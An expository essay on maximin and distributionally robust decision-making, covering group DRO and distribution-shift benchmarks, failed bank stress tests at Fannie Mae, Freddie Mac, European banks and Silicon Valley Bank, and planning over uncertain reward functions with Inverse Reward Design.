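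Sampling error still affects small groups more. With strong regularization, the model was 15.4 points less accurate on test photographs than on training photographs for the smallest Waterbirds group, but only 1.0 point less accurate for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. C = 2 worked best on Waterbirds. It adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, which has 56 examples, and 0.03 to that of the largest, which has about 3,500. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

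A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Much of the gain therefore comes simply from giving rare groups more weight. On MultiNLI, where a network judges whether two sentences agree, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), and group DRO reached 77.7%. Tuning was easier on Waterbirds than it would usually be, because the validation data show each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, whereas a typical user would have very few examples of the rare groups.

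### What a mixture can and cannot contain

A classifier that is right at least 91.4% of the time in every group is right at least that often under any mixture of the groups, but only if the distribution of photographs within each group stays the same. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are all bamboo or broadleaf forest, so no mixture of its four groups contains a photograph of a gull on a city street, even though most people would describe that as a waterbird on land.

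Group DRO can still help when the named groups are somewhat wrong. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label and instead supplied labels for wearing lipstick and four other, mostly irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. This is encouraging, but lipstick closely tracks gender in photographs of celebrities, and a user who has not thought of gender may not have a label that tracks it so well.

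### A hospital that was not in the training data

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, reports how group DRO performs in conditions absent from training. In one dataset, Camelyon17, a classifier looks for tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the dataset has 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from a different one. Group DRO's ambiguity set contains every mixture of the three training hospitals' data distributions.

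With ordinary training, accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new hospital. Some of the drop may be because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO on five of the datasets.

| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Wheat heads in fields on another continent | 51.2% | 47.9% |
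| Product reviews by new customers, 10th percentile of customers | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Code completion in new repositories, class and method names | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Online comments, worst of the known groups | 56.0% | 70.0% |

Group DRO scored higher than ordinary training only on the online comments, where the training data include all the groups. It scored lower on the other nine datasets, which all involve new conditions. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, as at the new hospital, where accuracy typically varied by six or seven points. But if the two methods were equally good, ordinary training would score higher on all nine only about once in 500 times.

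These failures are unsurprising, because training a classifier to guard against the hardest of three hospitals prepares it for a fourth only if the fourth differs from those three in the same way they differ from each other. *WILDS* notes that group DRO was designed for changes in the proportions of known groups and that the other tests are included for completeness.

Even when the groups are known, the worst one may have a high error for reasons that training can't fix. The same researchers trained models to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The predictions were worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training on those groups alone did not help. They attribute the gap to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing. In such a case, group DRO could reduce accuracy on other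 groups without improving the worst one.

### When a divergence set returns the ordinary classifier

With a KL set of moderate radius, the user does not have to name groups. But Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) that, for classification error, such a set can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the worst-case distribution raises the probability of every misclassified example by the same factor and lowers that of the rest. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate and rises with it. With a radius of 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 5% becomes about 38%, and one of 10% becomes almost 50%. These certificates are high, but the classifier with the lowest ordinary error still has the lowest worst-case error.

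The result holds for any f-divergence, a family of measures that includes KL, provided the set allows every reweighting of individual examples within its radius. It also requires a worst-case error below 100%. With a KL radius of 0.5, only classifiers that are wrong more than 61% of the time fail this second condition.

Training normally uses a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, because the number of mistakes is hard to minimize directly. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for common smooth losses. If the classifier can be any function and the training distribution is known exactly, some solution to the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. With finite data and a restricted classifier that outputs a single number, they show that the robust problem behaves like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more.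 The robust classifier can therefore differ from the ordinary one in practice, but the difference may just be greater sensitivity to outliers.

The equivalence no longer holds when the ambiguity set is defined over groups. Suppose 10% of examples belong to a rare group. Classifier A is wrong on 4% of the common group and 40% of the rare one, or 7.6% overall, while classifier B is wrong on 9% of each. Ordinary training and DRO with the KL set both select A, but group DRO selects B, because B's worst-group error is 9% and A's is 40%.

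Hu and colleagues tested an ambiguity set that limits how far the proportions of groups can change. On a census dataset used to predict whether someone has a high income, they grouped people by whether their income was actually high. Under the worst allowed proportions, the error was 19.1% with this grouped set and 30.4% with both ordinary training and the set that reweights individuals. On the original proportions, the error was 18.7% with the grouped set and 15.3% with ordinary training. Across eight datasets, the grouped set gave the lowest worst-case error on seven and tied with ordinary training on the eighth. But all the tested shifts lay inside the grouped set, so the results show only that it works when the user has specified the right kind of shift.

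### When the same inputs have different labels

A classifier's data may shift in the mix of inputs, called an X-shift, or in the relation between inputs and labels, called a Y|X-shift. For a classifier that predicts income, a larger share of older workers is an X-shift, while higher earnings in another state for workers of the same age and occupation are a Y|X-shift.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied five tabular datasets and more than 86,000 model configurations. They found that Y|X-shifts were the most prevalent, although most benchmarks implicitly focus on X-shifts.

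*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the two by comparing inputs that occur in both the old and new data. Suppose a classifier's error rises from 10% to 20%. If its error on the shared inputs is 12% under the old relation between inputs and labels, 2 points of the increase come from a greater share of familiar but harder cases. If its error on the same inputs is 17% under the new relation, another 5 points come from the Y|X-shift. The remaining 3 points come from inputs that were rare or absent in the old data. Possible remedies include reweighting the old data for the first cause, finding a missing feature for the second and collecting new examples for the third.

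Mixtures of groups include some Y|X-shifts, but for any given input, the probability of a label under a mixture lies between the lowest and highest probabilities among the groups. A KL set can include Y|X-shifts beyond that range, but its worst case simply raises the probability of examples with high losses. A real change in incomes or medical practice needn't follow the pattern of the classifier's mistakes.

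*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places in census data, cites earlier findings that distributionally robust methods were ineffective on real tabular shifts. It explains that under a Y|X-shift the old data may reveal little about the new distribution. Its method adds outside information by using a language model to represent what each feature means and facts about the place.

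In a 2025 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues found that implementation details affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. If this holds generally, a user with limited time to improve a classifier should probably work on the model and its tuning before comparing divergences.

### A promotion that changed the customers

Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift that an American online retailer encountered. The retailer wanted to predict which new customers would make no further purchase within a year. It trained its model on customers who made their first purchase between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it introduced a "buy one, get two free" promotion. Its earlier discounts had been 20% or less. It used the model on customers who joined from October 2013 to February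 2014.

The researchers measured how often a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen customer who leaves than to one who stays. This fell from 72.9% to 67.6% for a neural network, and from 73.6% to 68.6% for a model based on decision trees. The mix of customers had changed, and so apparently had their behaviour. Before the promotion, large discounts offered by email went with a higher predicted risk of leaving, and afterwards with a lower one. (The reversal comes from comparing two separately trained models, so other features that changed at the same time may explain part of it.)

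No grouping of the 2012 customers could have supplied examples of people who joined for the new promotion. But the company knew about the promotion a year before it began using the model. Although it did not yet have outcomes for those customers, it could have tested how the model would perform if the effect of discounts weakened or reversed. Duan and colleagues recommend such tests, using simulated shifts, alongside distributionally robust training.

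### Sets that describe the expected change

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) presents a method that lets the user define the ambiguity set by specifying which conditional probabilities may change. The method then searches for the combination of changes that most worsens a given classifier's performance. In one test with artificial images of faces, the search had 31 adjustable quantities, which altered how often attributes such as baldness or smiling occurred in particular circumstances. The sum of their squares had to equal 4. The result is a list of specific changes, so someone who knows the application can judge whether they are plausible. But the method cannot find changes in conditional probabilities that the user did not specify.

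Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, instead use a diffusion model to propose the changes. A diffusion model learns to produce new examples by gradually removing noise from random inputs. They adjust the model to produce examples on which the classifier has a high loss, while limiting the model's error in recovering the original training data from noise. If that error exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises the penalty for it. The classifier trains on the resulting examples, and the process repeats.

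This limit also bounds the reversed KL divergence, so the set can include examples unlike any in the observed data. The certificate therefore depends on what the diffusion model can produce rather than on the user's list of possible outcomes. A model trained on data from three hospitals may generate new combinations of their colours and textures, but has no information about a fourth hospital's scanner.

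Wen and Yang report that, in image classification and time-series prediction, their method did better under shift than other robust methods based on generative models. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) uses a similar set to predict how much computing capacity a language-model service will need. In simulations with several kinds of shift, its method had better average and worst-case results than older robust methods and data augmentation. These results are promising, but they come from one research group testing its own methods. They would be more convincing if other researchers found the same on Y|X-shifts like the retailer's.

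### Whether robust training helps when the set is wrong

Robust training may still help when the ambiguity set excludes the true distribution, because it can act as regularization. Sagawa and colleagues cite work showing this for small divergence sets. The earlier formulas imply that training with a small KL set favours classifiers whose losses vary less, and that training with a Wasserstein set favours those whose loss changes slowly with the input. Either property may help under a shift outside the ambiguity set, and the lipstick experiment shows that robustness to one choice of groups can carry over to another.

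However, regularization helps only if it discourages the classifier from relying on whatever will change. On Waterbirds, strong regularization with ordinary training reduced worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The same penalty helped greatly when training also used the right groups, so regularization alone did not produce the gain.

Robust training also often reduces accuracy on the original distribution, and this loss can carry over to new conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* found a strong correlation between accuracy on original and shifted data across many models, although the correlation was weaker for the tumour dataset. For tabular data, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also suggests that improving accuracy on the original distribution is likely to improve it under shift. It proposes group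 DRO as one part of hybrid methods, which seems sensible when the user can name groups whose proportions are likely to change.

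## Bank stress tests that left out the crises that followed

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other lenders. In a stress test, a supervisor lists a few bad scenarios, such as a recession with falling house prices, and estimates what each bank would lose in them. The bank then needs enough capital to get through the worst one:

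required capital = minimum that must remain + max over s in S of ℓ(x, s)

Here S is the list of scenarios, x is the bank's portfolio and ℓ(x, s) is its estimated loss in scenario s. The supervisor judges each level of capital by the least that would remain in any scenario, so this is a maximin decision over a very short list. The certificate holds if the actual crisis is no worse than the listed scenarios, the loss estimates are right, and the bank keeps the tested portfolio. None of these conditions held for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

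### The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs the test that their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), applied from 2002 to 2008.

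A 1992 law outlined the test. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions, plus another 30% for management and operations risk. The law required two interest-rate scenarios, one in which the ten-year Treasury yield fell and one in which it rose steeply, for example from a recent average of 5% to 8.75%.

For credit losses, OFHEO had to find the worst episode on record for loans made over at least two consecutive years in adjoining states that together had at least 5% of the US population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The losses in the test had to be "reasonably related" to the losses on those loans. For house prices, OFHEO used the path of prices from 1984 to 1993 in the West South Central region, which includes Texas and three of those states. Prices on that path rise by 2% over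 the first ten quarters and then fall by 11% from their peak.

OFHEO used a statistical model to calculate the losses under this path. It estimated the model from a sample of loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. The model predicted defaults and early repayments from features such as the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the home, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the home was worth.

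In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies reported capital well above the test's requirement in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, up to June 2008. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while a simpler legal minimum required 3% to 4.5%, so the test did not determine how much capital the company had to hold. On 6 September 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

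### Scenario error and model error

US house prices started falling at the end of 2006 and dropped by almost 18%. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for assuming a smaller fall, because national price indices had never recorded one so large and the credit rating agencies missed it too. Requiring the companies to survive a scenario so extreme that they could never fail might also have cost more than it was worth. But Frame and colleagues do criticize OFHEO's assumption, copied from one region's history, that prices would rise for ten quarters before falling. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

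To isolate the model's errors, Frame and colleagues gave it the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. At the end of 2007, it still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but about 2.0% did. The actual rate reached 2.5% in 2008, while the prediction hardly changed. This is a Y|X-shift like those in the previous section, since the same house prices now led to more defaults. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%, but in data from 2001 to 2008, it was 16 times as likely.

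Re-estimating the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data would have halved the errors after 2006. Adding credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county-level house prices would have reduced them further, mostly because of the unemployment and house-price data.

Frame and colleagues then reran the whole test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The table shows when the estimated losses would first have exceeded 0.45% of the loans' value, the capital the law already required for guarantees.

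| House-price path | Original model | Re-estimated model with extra data |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's scenario | third quarter of 2008 | near the end of 2007 |
| Actual path after 2006 | fourth quarter of 2007 | third quarter of 2006 |

Correcting only the scenario or only the model would have given less than a year's warning, while correcting both would have given two years. By the time of the takeover, estimated losses under OFHEO's own scenario were 0.51% with the original model, 1.7% with the re-estimated one and 3.7% with the extra data. The model's flaws therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the scenario's. The model was also easier to fix, because the data for updating it were already available, whereas nobody in 2006 knew how house prices would move.

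### Loans made after the test

Even with both corrections, the calculation implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and attribute it to a rule that limited the test to loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. In the third quarter of 2008, expected losses under the best of the three models were 5.6% for loans from those two years, 1.4% for loans from 2004 and 0.3% for loans from 2003.

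The certificate argument assumes that the decision stays fixed after the calculation, but a mortgage company takes on new loans every day. Including future loans in the test would have required guessing their number and quality. In 2002, the US General Accounting Office advised against including them because choosing those assumptions was "inherently speculative". That is true, but leaving the loans out amounted to assuming they would never lose money.

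### European tests without a government default

In July 2010, when investors feared that some euro-area governments might default, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), the test marked down government bonds that banks intended to trade (the "trading book") but not the much larger holdings in the "banking book", where banks keep most of their other assets.

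Ireland's two largest banks passed the EU stress test. Bank of Ireland had €933 million more capital than it needed and Allied Irish Banks had €352 million more, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. Allied Irish passed only on the assumption that it would raise another €7.4 billion, The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported. By the end of November, both banks were waiting for bailouts from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

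Losses on ordinary loans seem to have been the larger problem in Ireland, so the omission of government defaults probably does not explain the Irish failures. Under the 2011 test's tougher assumptions about the Irish economy and property market, the core capital of the three Irish banks it covered fell from 6.2% of risk-weighted assets to −0.1% after two years of stress, before counting new capital. (Risk-weighted assets count safer assets at less than full value.)

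For the 2011 test, the new European Banking Authority required banks to set aside money against government bonds in the banking book too. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) explains the calculation. A bond with the lowest rating short of default was given a 36% probability of default, and a default was assumed to cost 40% of the bond's value, so the bank had to set aside about 15%. But if these figures are right, a bank that holds such a bond loses either nothing or at least 40%. The test counted the average loss rather than the loss from a default, which is odd for a worst-case exercise.

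The provisions came to about €11.5 billion, although the banks held about €1.8 trillion of EU government debt. A 50% loss on their €98 billion of Greek government debt alone would have cost about €49 billion. The European Banking Authority said its approach was consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. It argued the direct losses from a worse crisis would fall mainly on banks in the affected countries, and Greek banks did hold two-thirds of the Greek debt. It also warned indirect effects, such as banks elsewhere struggling to borrow, could be larger.

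Both Belgian banks in the test, Dexia and KBC, finished the adverse scenario with core capital above 10%, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Less than 12 weeks later, Dexia was close to collapse, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*. The two banks together held only about €4 billion of Greek government debt, so losses on it were probably too small to cause this. Dexia depended on short-term loans, which lenders were withdrawing. The test assumed that borrowing would become more expensive, but not that lenders would stop lending.

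Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports that the European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had deteriorated since July. This is a weak defence, because a stress test is meant to show what happens if conditions deteriorate. The authority's chairman, Andrea Enria, conceded that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt.

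### Silicon Valley Bank and rising interest rates

In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, yields on US government bonds fell to very low levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Mises Wire, a site that advocates free markets, reports that the ten-year yield dropped to 0.7% in this scenario. It adds that the baseline scenario, in which the yield rose to 2.5%, may have been worse for banks, because existing bonds lose value when rates rise.

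Interest rates rose quickly from March 2022. Silicon Valley Bank had removed its protection against rising rates and was guarding against falling ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the bank's failure. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling bonds and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

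Silicon Valley Bank was not included in the 2022 test. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank's first supervisory stress test would have come in 2024. Under the rules that applied before 2019, it would have been tested in 2020 and every year after that. But a test that assumed falling interest rates would probably not have revealed the bank's main weakness.

Other supervisory tests had included rising rates, such as the one in the 1992 law for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Federal Reserve usually tested banks against a recession with falling rates, but it departed from that scenario in 2013 and 2015, according to CU Times' *Feds bank tests overlooked risk of rapid rise in interest rates* (2023). Steven Kelly, a researcher at Yale, told the magazine that a stress test may have been the wrong tool for a problem inherent in the bank's business model. He still thought the Federal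 Reserve had missed an opportunity by leaving rising rates out of its 2022 test.

### Why tests leave scenarios out

Supervisors rely on past crises because these are easier to defend than invented ones. They can point to the regional losses of the 1980s, or to the fall in interest rates during the financial crisis of 2007–09, after which the United States began regular stress tests of large banks. But a list of past crises, like a KL set around a sample, contains no outcome worse than the worst on record.

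Including a scenario can also be politically damaging. If European supervisors had published a test in which Greece defaulted, they would have contradicted their governments' promises and might have frightened investors. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that supervisors usually keep individual banks' results confidential, which lets them test severe scenarios without alarming the public, and that published tests generally use less extreme scenarios.

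OFHEO faced pressure from the companies it regulated. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After the agency investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, one year's budget initially included a condition that OFHEO's director be replaced. Frame and colleagues conclude that OFHEO's staff would have been reluctant to make changes that hurt the companies.

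Publishing a stress test lets banks adapt to it. The 1992 law required OFHEO to give enough detail for anyone with the data to run the test, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Frame and colleagues argue that this made the model cumbersome to update and let the companies take on risks that the model captured poorly. They infer this from the companies' incentives and do not measure how much the companies changed their lending in response.

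### Whether capital for one crisis covers another

Leaving out a scenario may matter less than it seems, because capital raised to survive a recession can also absorb losses on government bonds. The 2011 European test gives some evidence for this. Banks raised about €50 billion between January and April 2011, partly to do well in the test, and all of it could also have covered losses that the test left out. The new capital reduced the number of banks below the pass mark from 20 to 8, and the total shortfall from about €27 billion to €2.5 billion. For the three Irish banks, it raised core capital at the end of the adverse scenario from −0.1% to 9.8%.

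A bank can also pass a harder test by changing what it holds. Suppose it has 8 of capital and 100 to invest. Business loans pay more than government bonds but lose 10% in the recession on the test's list, while the bonds lose nothing. The bank puts 80 in loans, the most its capital allows, and 20 in bonds. If interest rates rise, which is not on the list, the loans lose 2% and the bonds 20%. The total loss is 5.6, so the bank survives.

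Now the supervisor makes the recession harsher, so that loans lose 16%. If the bank keeps its portfolio and raises its capital to 12.8, it becomes safer in both crises. But if it keeps its capital at 8, it must cut its loans to 50 and put the other 50 in bonds. It then loses 11 when interest rates rise, more than its capital of 8. Making a tested scenario harsher can therefore leave a bank more exposed to one that the test leaves out.

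Capital is also less useful against a run. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's main capital ratio was 12.1%, well above its requirement. Counting the unrealized losses on bonds it was prepared to sell would have lowered the ratio to 10.4%. That figure still leaves out large unrealized losses on bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that higher requirements may not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

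### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

A supervisor can set a limit on how implausible a scenario may be and have a computer search for the most damaging one within that limit, instead of picking scenarios by hand. In 2009, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues proposed such a search, which uses a statistical distribution of risk factors, such as interest rates and house prices, to determine which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

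Suppose that only two factors matter, the fall in house prices and the rise in interest rates, and that they are independent and normally distributed. If both are measured in standard deviations, a plausibility limit of 3 allows any combination whose squares add up to 9 or less. One bank loses 4 for each standard deviation that house prices fall and 3 for each standard deviation that interest rates rise. Another loses nothing when house prices fall and 5 for each standard deviation that interest rates rise.

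If the supervisor picks a house-price crash of 3 units with unchanged interest rates, the first bank loses 12 and the second loses nothing. The search finds a worst-case loss of 15 for each. The first bank's worst scenario is a house-price fall of 2.4 with an interest-rate rise of 1.8, while the second bank's is a rate rise of 3. A supervisor using this search would have been more likely to notice a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, if the test included it.

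Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, search over distributions instead of single scenarios. They point out that hand-picked scenarios may miss dangerous possibilities or be too implausible to take seriously. They consider only distributions within a set KL divergence of a reference distribution, so the worst case is the exponential reweighting described earlier. In the example, with a KL radius of 4.5, each bank's worst expected loss is 15. The radius here represents how severe a crisis the supervisor wants banks to survive, so sampling error doesn't help in choosing it.

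Searching for the worst scenario also makes it harder for banks to adapt to the test, because the worst scenario changes with the portfolio. A bank that moved from loans into bonds to pass a recession test would then be tested against a rate rise. But results are harder to compare or combine when each bank has its own scenario. The European Banking Authority used one scenario that was consistent across the EU, and it acknowledged that the main danger in some countries might be different, such as a fall in the currency that hurts borrowers with foreign-currency loans.

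The search still depends on history through the reference distribution. If interest rates usually fell when house prices did, the supervisor might assume a correlation of −0.6 between falling house prices and rising rates. The first bank's worst loss then drops from 15 to 9.8, because a housing crash with rising interest rates now counts as less plausible. If the reference distribution gives a government default zero probability, Breuer and Csiszár's search cannot include it at any radius.

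The search also relies on the supervisor's loss model. OFHEO's original model did not show a shortfall until late 2007 even with the actual path of house prices, so choosing a better path would not have been enough. Likewise, if the model assumes that depositors will not withdraw their money, no combination of house prices and interest rates will produce a run.

### Official changes in 2025 and 2026

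European supervisors use more varied scenarios than the Federal Reserve. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) run "exploratory" scenarios every other year, as Feldberg (2024) told a congressional committee, and the ECB's 2024 exercise covered a cyberattack. The Federal Reserve added some variety in 2023 by testing the largest banks' trading books against an additional market shock. It did not use the results to set capital requirements, according to *Quick thoughts on the 2023 stress* (bankregblog, 2023).

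In November 2025, the ECB published an article by Vallotto (2025) with a framework for judging how severe and plausible the scenarios in EU-wide stress tests are. Some of its indicators compare a scenario with history, while others are forward-looking and could help when the main danger has no close precedent.

The Federal Reserve has concentrated on making its stress tests more open. In an October 2025 memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, staff recommended publishing the test's models and the 2026 scenarios for public comment, and adding guides for how more of the scenario variables should move. A later Federal Reserve memo on the final 2026 scenarios describes smaller shocks to certain securities and commodities than in the original proposal.

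In the final scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). This housing crash is much worse than the one that followed 2006. Banks' capital requirements from the test stay unchanged until 2027. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the delay would let the Fed correct deficiencies in the models in response to comments.

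Outside experts may well find such deficiencies, but OFHEO also published its proposals for comment, and its final rule still assumed that house prices would rise for ten quarters. The Federal Reserve has more freedom to revise its models and can change its scenarios every year. But once banks can calculate their results in advance, they can also work out which risks the test does not penalize.

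## Planning for the worst of several candidate reward functions

In the cases so far, decision-makers were unsure how likely each outcome was but mostly knew how to score it. Someone programming a delivery robot may be able to predict where each route will take the robot, but not know exactly how much a late parcel matters compared with a trampled flower bed. A reward function assigns scores to outcomes, and a planner or learning system tries to maximize the score. If several reward functions seem plausible, the planner can apply maximin and choose the plan whose lowest score across them is highest.

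### The same formula, with rewards in place of distributions

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the robot is in some state s, takes an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with known probabilities. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes a policy's expected total reward as a weighted sum, which in simplified form is:

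V(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) × r(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The total is linear in the rewards, just as an expected loss is linear in the probabilities. Maximin over a set R of reward functions therefore has the same form as the min-sup problem, with the signs reversed:

max over π of [ min over r in R of V(π, r) ]

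The result is the certificate J. If R is a finite list, a linear program finds the best policy.

As with mixtures of distributions, the certificate also holds for every weighted average of the candidates. The set of all these averages is the convex hull of R. Now suppose the true reward function r* lies outside the hull. Let r′ be the closest member of the hull, and let d be the largest difference between r* and r′ for any state and action. The discounted visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), so:

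V(π, r*) ≥ V(π, r′) − d/(1 − γ) ≥ J − d/(1 − γ)

This bound is useful only if we know how far the true reward function is from the set, as with the slope for distributions outside a Wasserstein set. An error of 0.1 per step can reduce the total discounted reward by 10 with γ = 0.99, and by 100 with γ = 0.999.

The loss comes near this limit only if the policy spends most of its time where the error is large. This can easily happen, because a planner seeks out states whose rewards are overestimated. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where the reward function is wrong at just one state, which is useful only as a step towards a goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M but commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. If the reward function wrongly assigns M/20 to the intermediate state, an agent that maximizes its average reward stays in that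 state forever.

The best maximin policy may have to randomize. An example from Grand-Clément has one state and two actions. One candidate gives a reward of 1 for the left action and 0 for the right, and the other candidate does the reverse. With γ = 0.9, always taking the same action guarantees a return of 0, while tossing a coin at every step guarantees an expected return of 5. If the robot could observe its rewards, it could toss the coin once, see which action earns the reward and stick with it, which guarantees 9.5. But the guarantee drops back to 5 if the set also includes the average of the two candidates, which gives 0.5 for either action. In most applications the robot can't observe its rewards anyway, because it has no sensor that measures what the designer wants.

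### A harm that no candidate counts

Suppose each plan has two benefits, x and y, and a harm, h. The candidate reward functions are 2x + y, x + 2y and 1.5x + 1.5y, but the true one is 1.5x + 1.5y − 4h.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and harm (x, y, h) | 3, 3, 0 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Lowest score over the three candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Score under an extra candidate, x + 2y − 4h | 9 | 0 |
| True value | 9 | 0 |

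Maximin selects plan B with a certificate of 12, but its true value is 0. B scores exactly 12 under all three candidates, so the planner sees no disagreement that could signal a problem, and averaging the candidates would lead to the same choice. Harm is a shared blind spot here, meaning a feature of outcomes that affects their true value but that every member of the set omits or misestimates in the same direction. Every weighted average of the candidates omits it too. For a single decision the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 1, and the true score of B is 12 below its score under any member of the hull. The bound is therefore 12 − 12 = 0, which is correct, but calculating it requires knowing about the harm.

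Adding the candidate x + 2y − 4h makes the planner choose A over B, because it lowers B's worst score to 0 and leaves A's at 9. The truth is still outside the hull, since no average of the four candidates has the right weights on both the harm and the benefits. Any penalty above 1 per unit of harm would also bring B's worst score below 9, even though the true penalty is 4. But if the harm doesn't matter, choosing A gives up 3, and a planner that penalized every conceivable side effect would find few acceptable plans.

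### Treating the written reward function as evidence

A designer cannot deliberately add a candidate for a harm she hasn't thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to generate such candidates automatically. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She forgets that the robot might encounter lava, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary score.

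Their method treats what she wrote as evidence about what she wants. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features, w·φ, where φ might count the squares of each terrain on the robot's path. The method assumes that she tends to write weights that produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, called the training environment. If the true weights are w, the probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to exp(β × w·φ̃). Here φ̃ is the average feature count that results from using w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at design. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

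P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the weights she could have written.

Suppose the training map has one route without grass and another with four squares of grass, and neither crosses lava. The designer could have written weights that favour either route, and she chose ones that favour the route without grass. With β = 1, the probability that she makes this choice is 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or 98%, if the true weight on grass is −1, and 2% if it is +1. If −1 and +1 were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of −1 is 98%. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero for both routes, so its posterior is the same as its prior.

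The robot's posterior therefore includes weights that make lava very bad, harmless or even good. Maximizing the average reward over the posterior would ignore this uncertainty, because it is equivalent to using the average weights. If good and bad weights on lava are equally likely, the average is zero and the robot may drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

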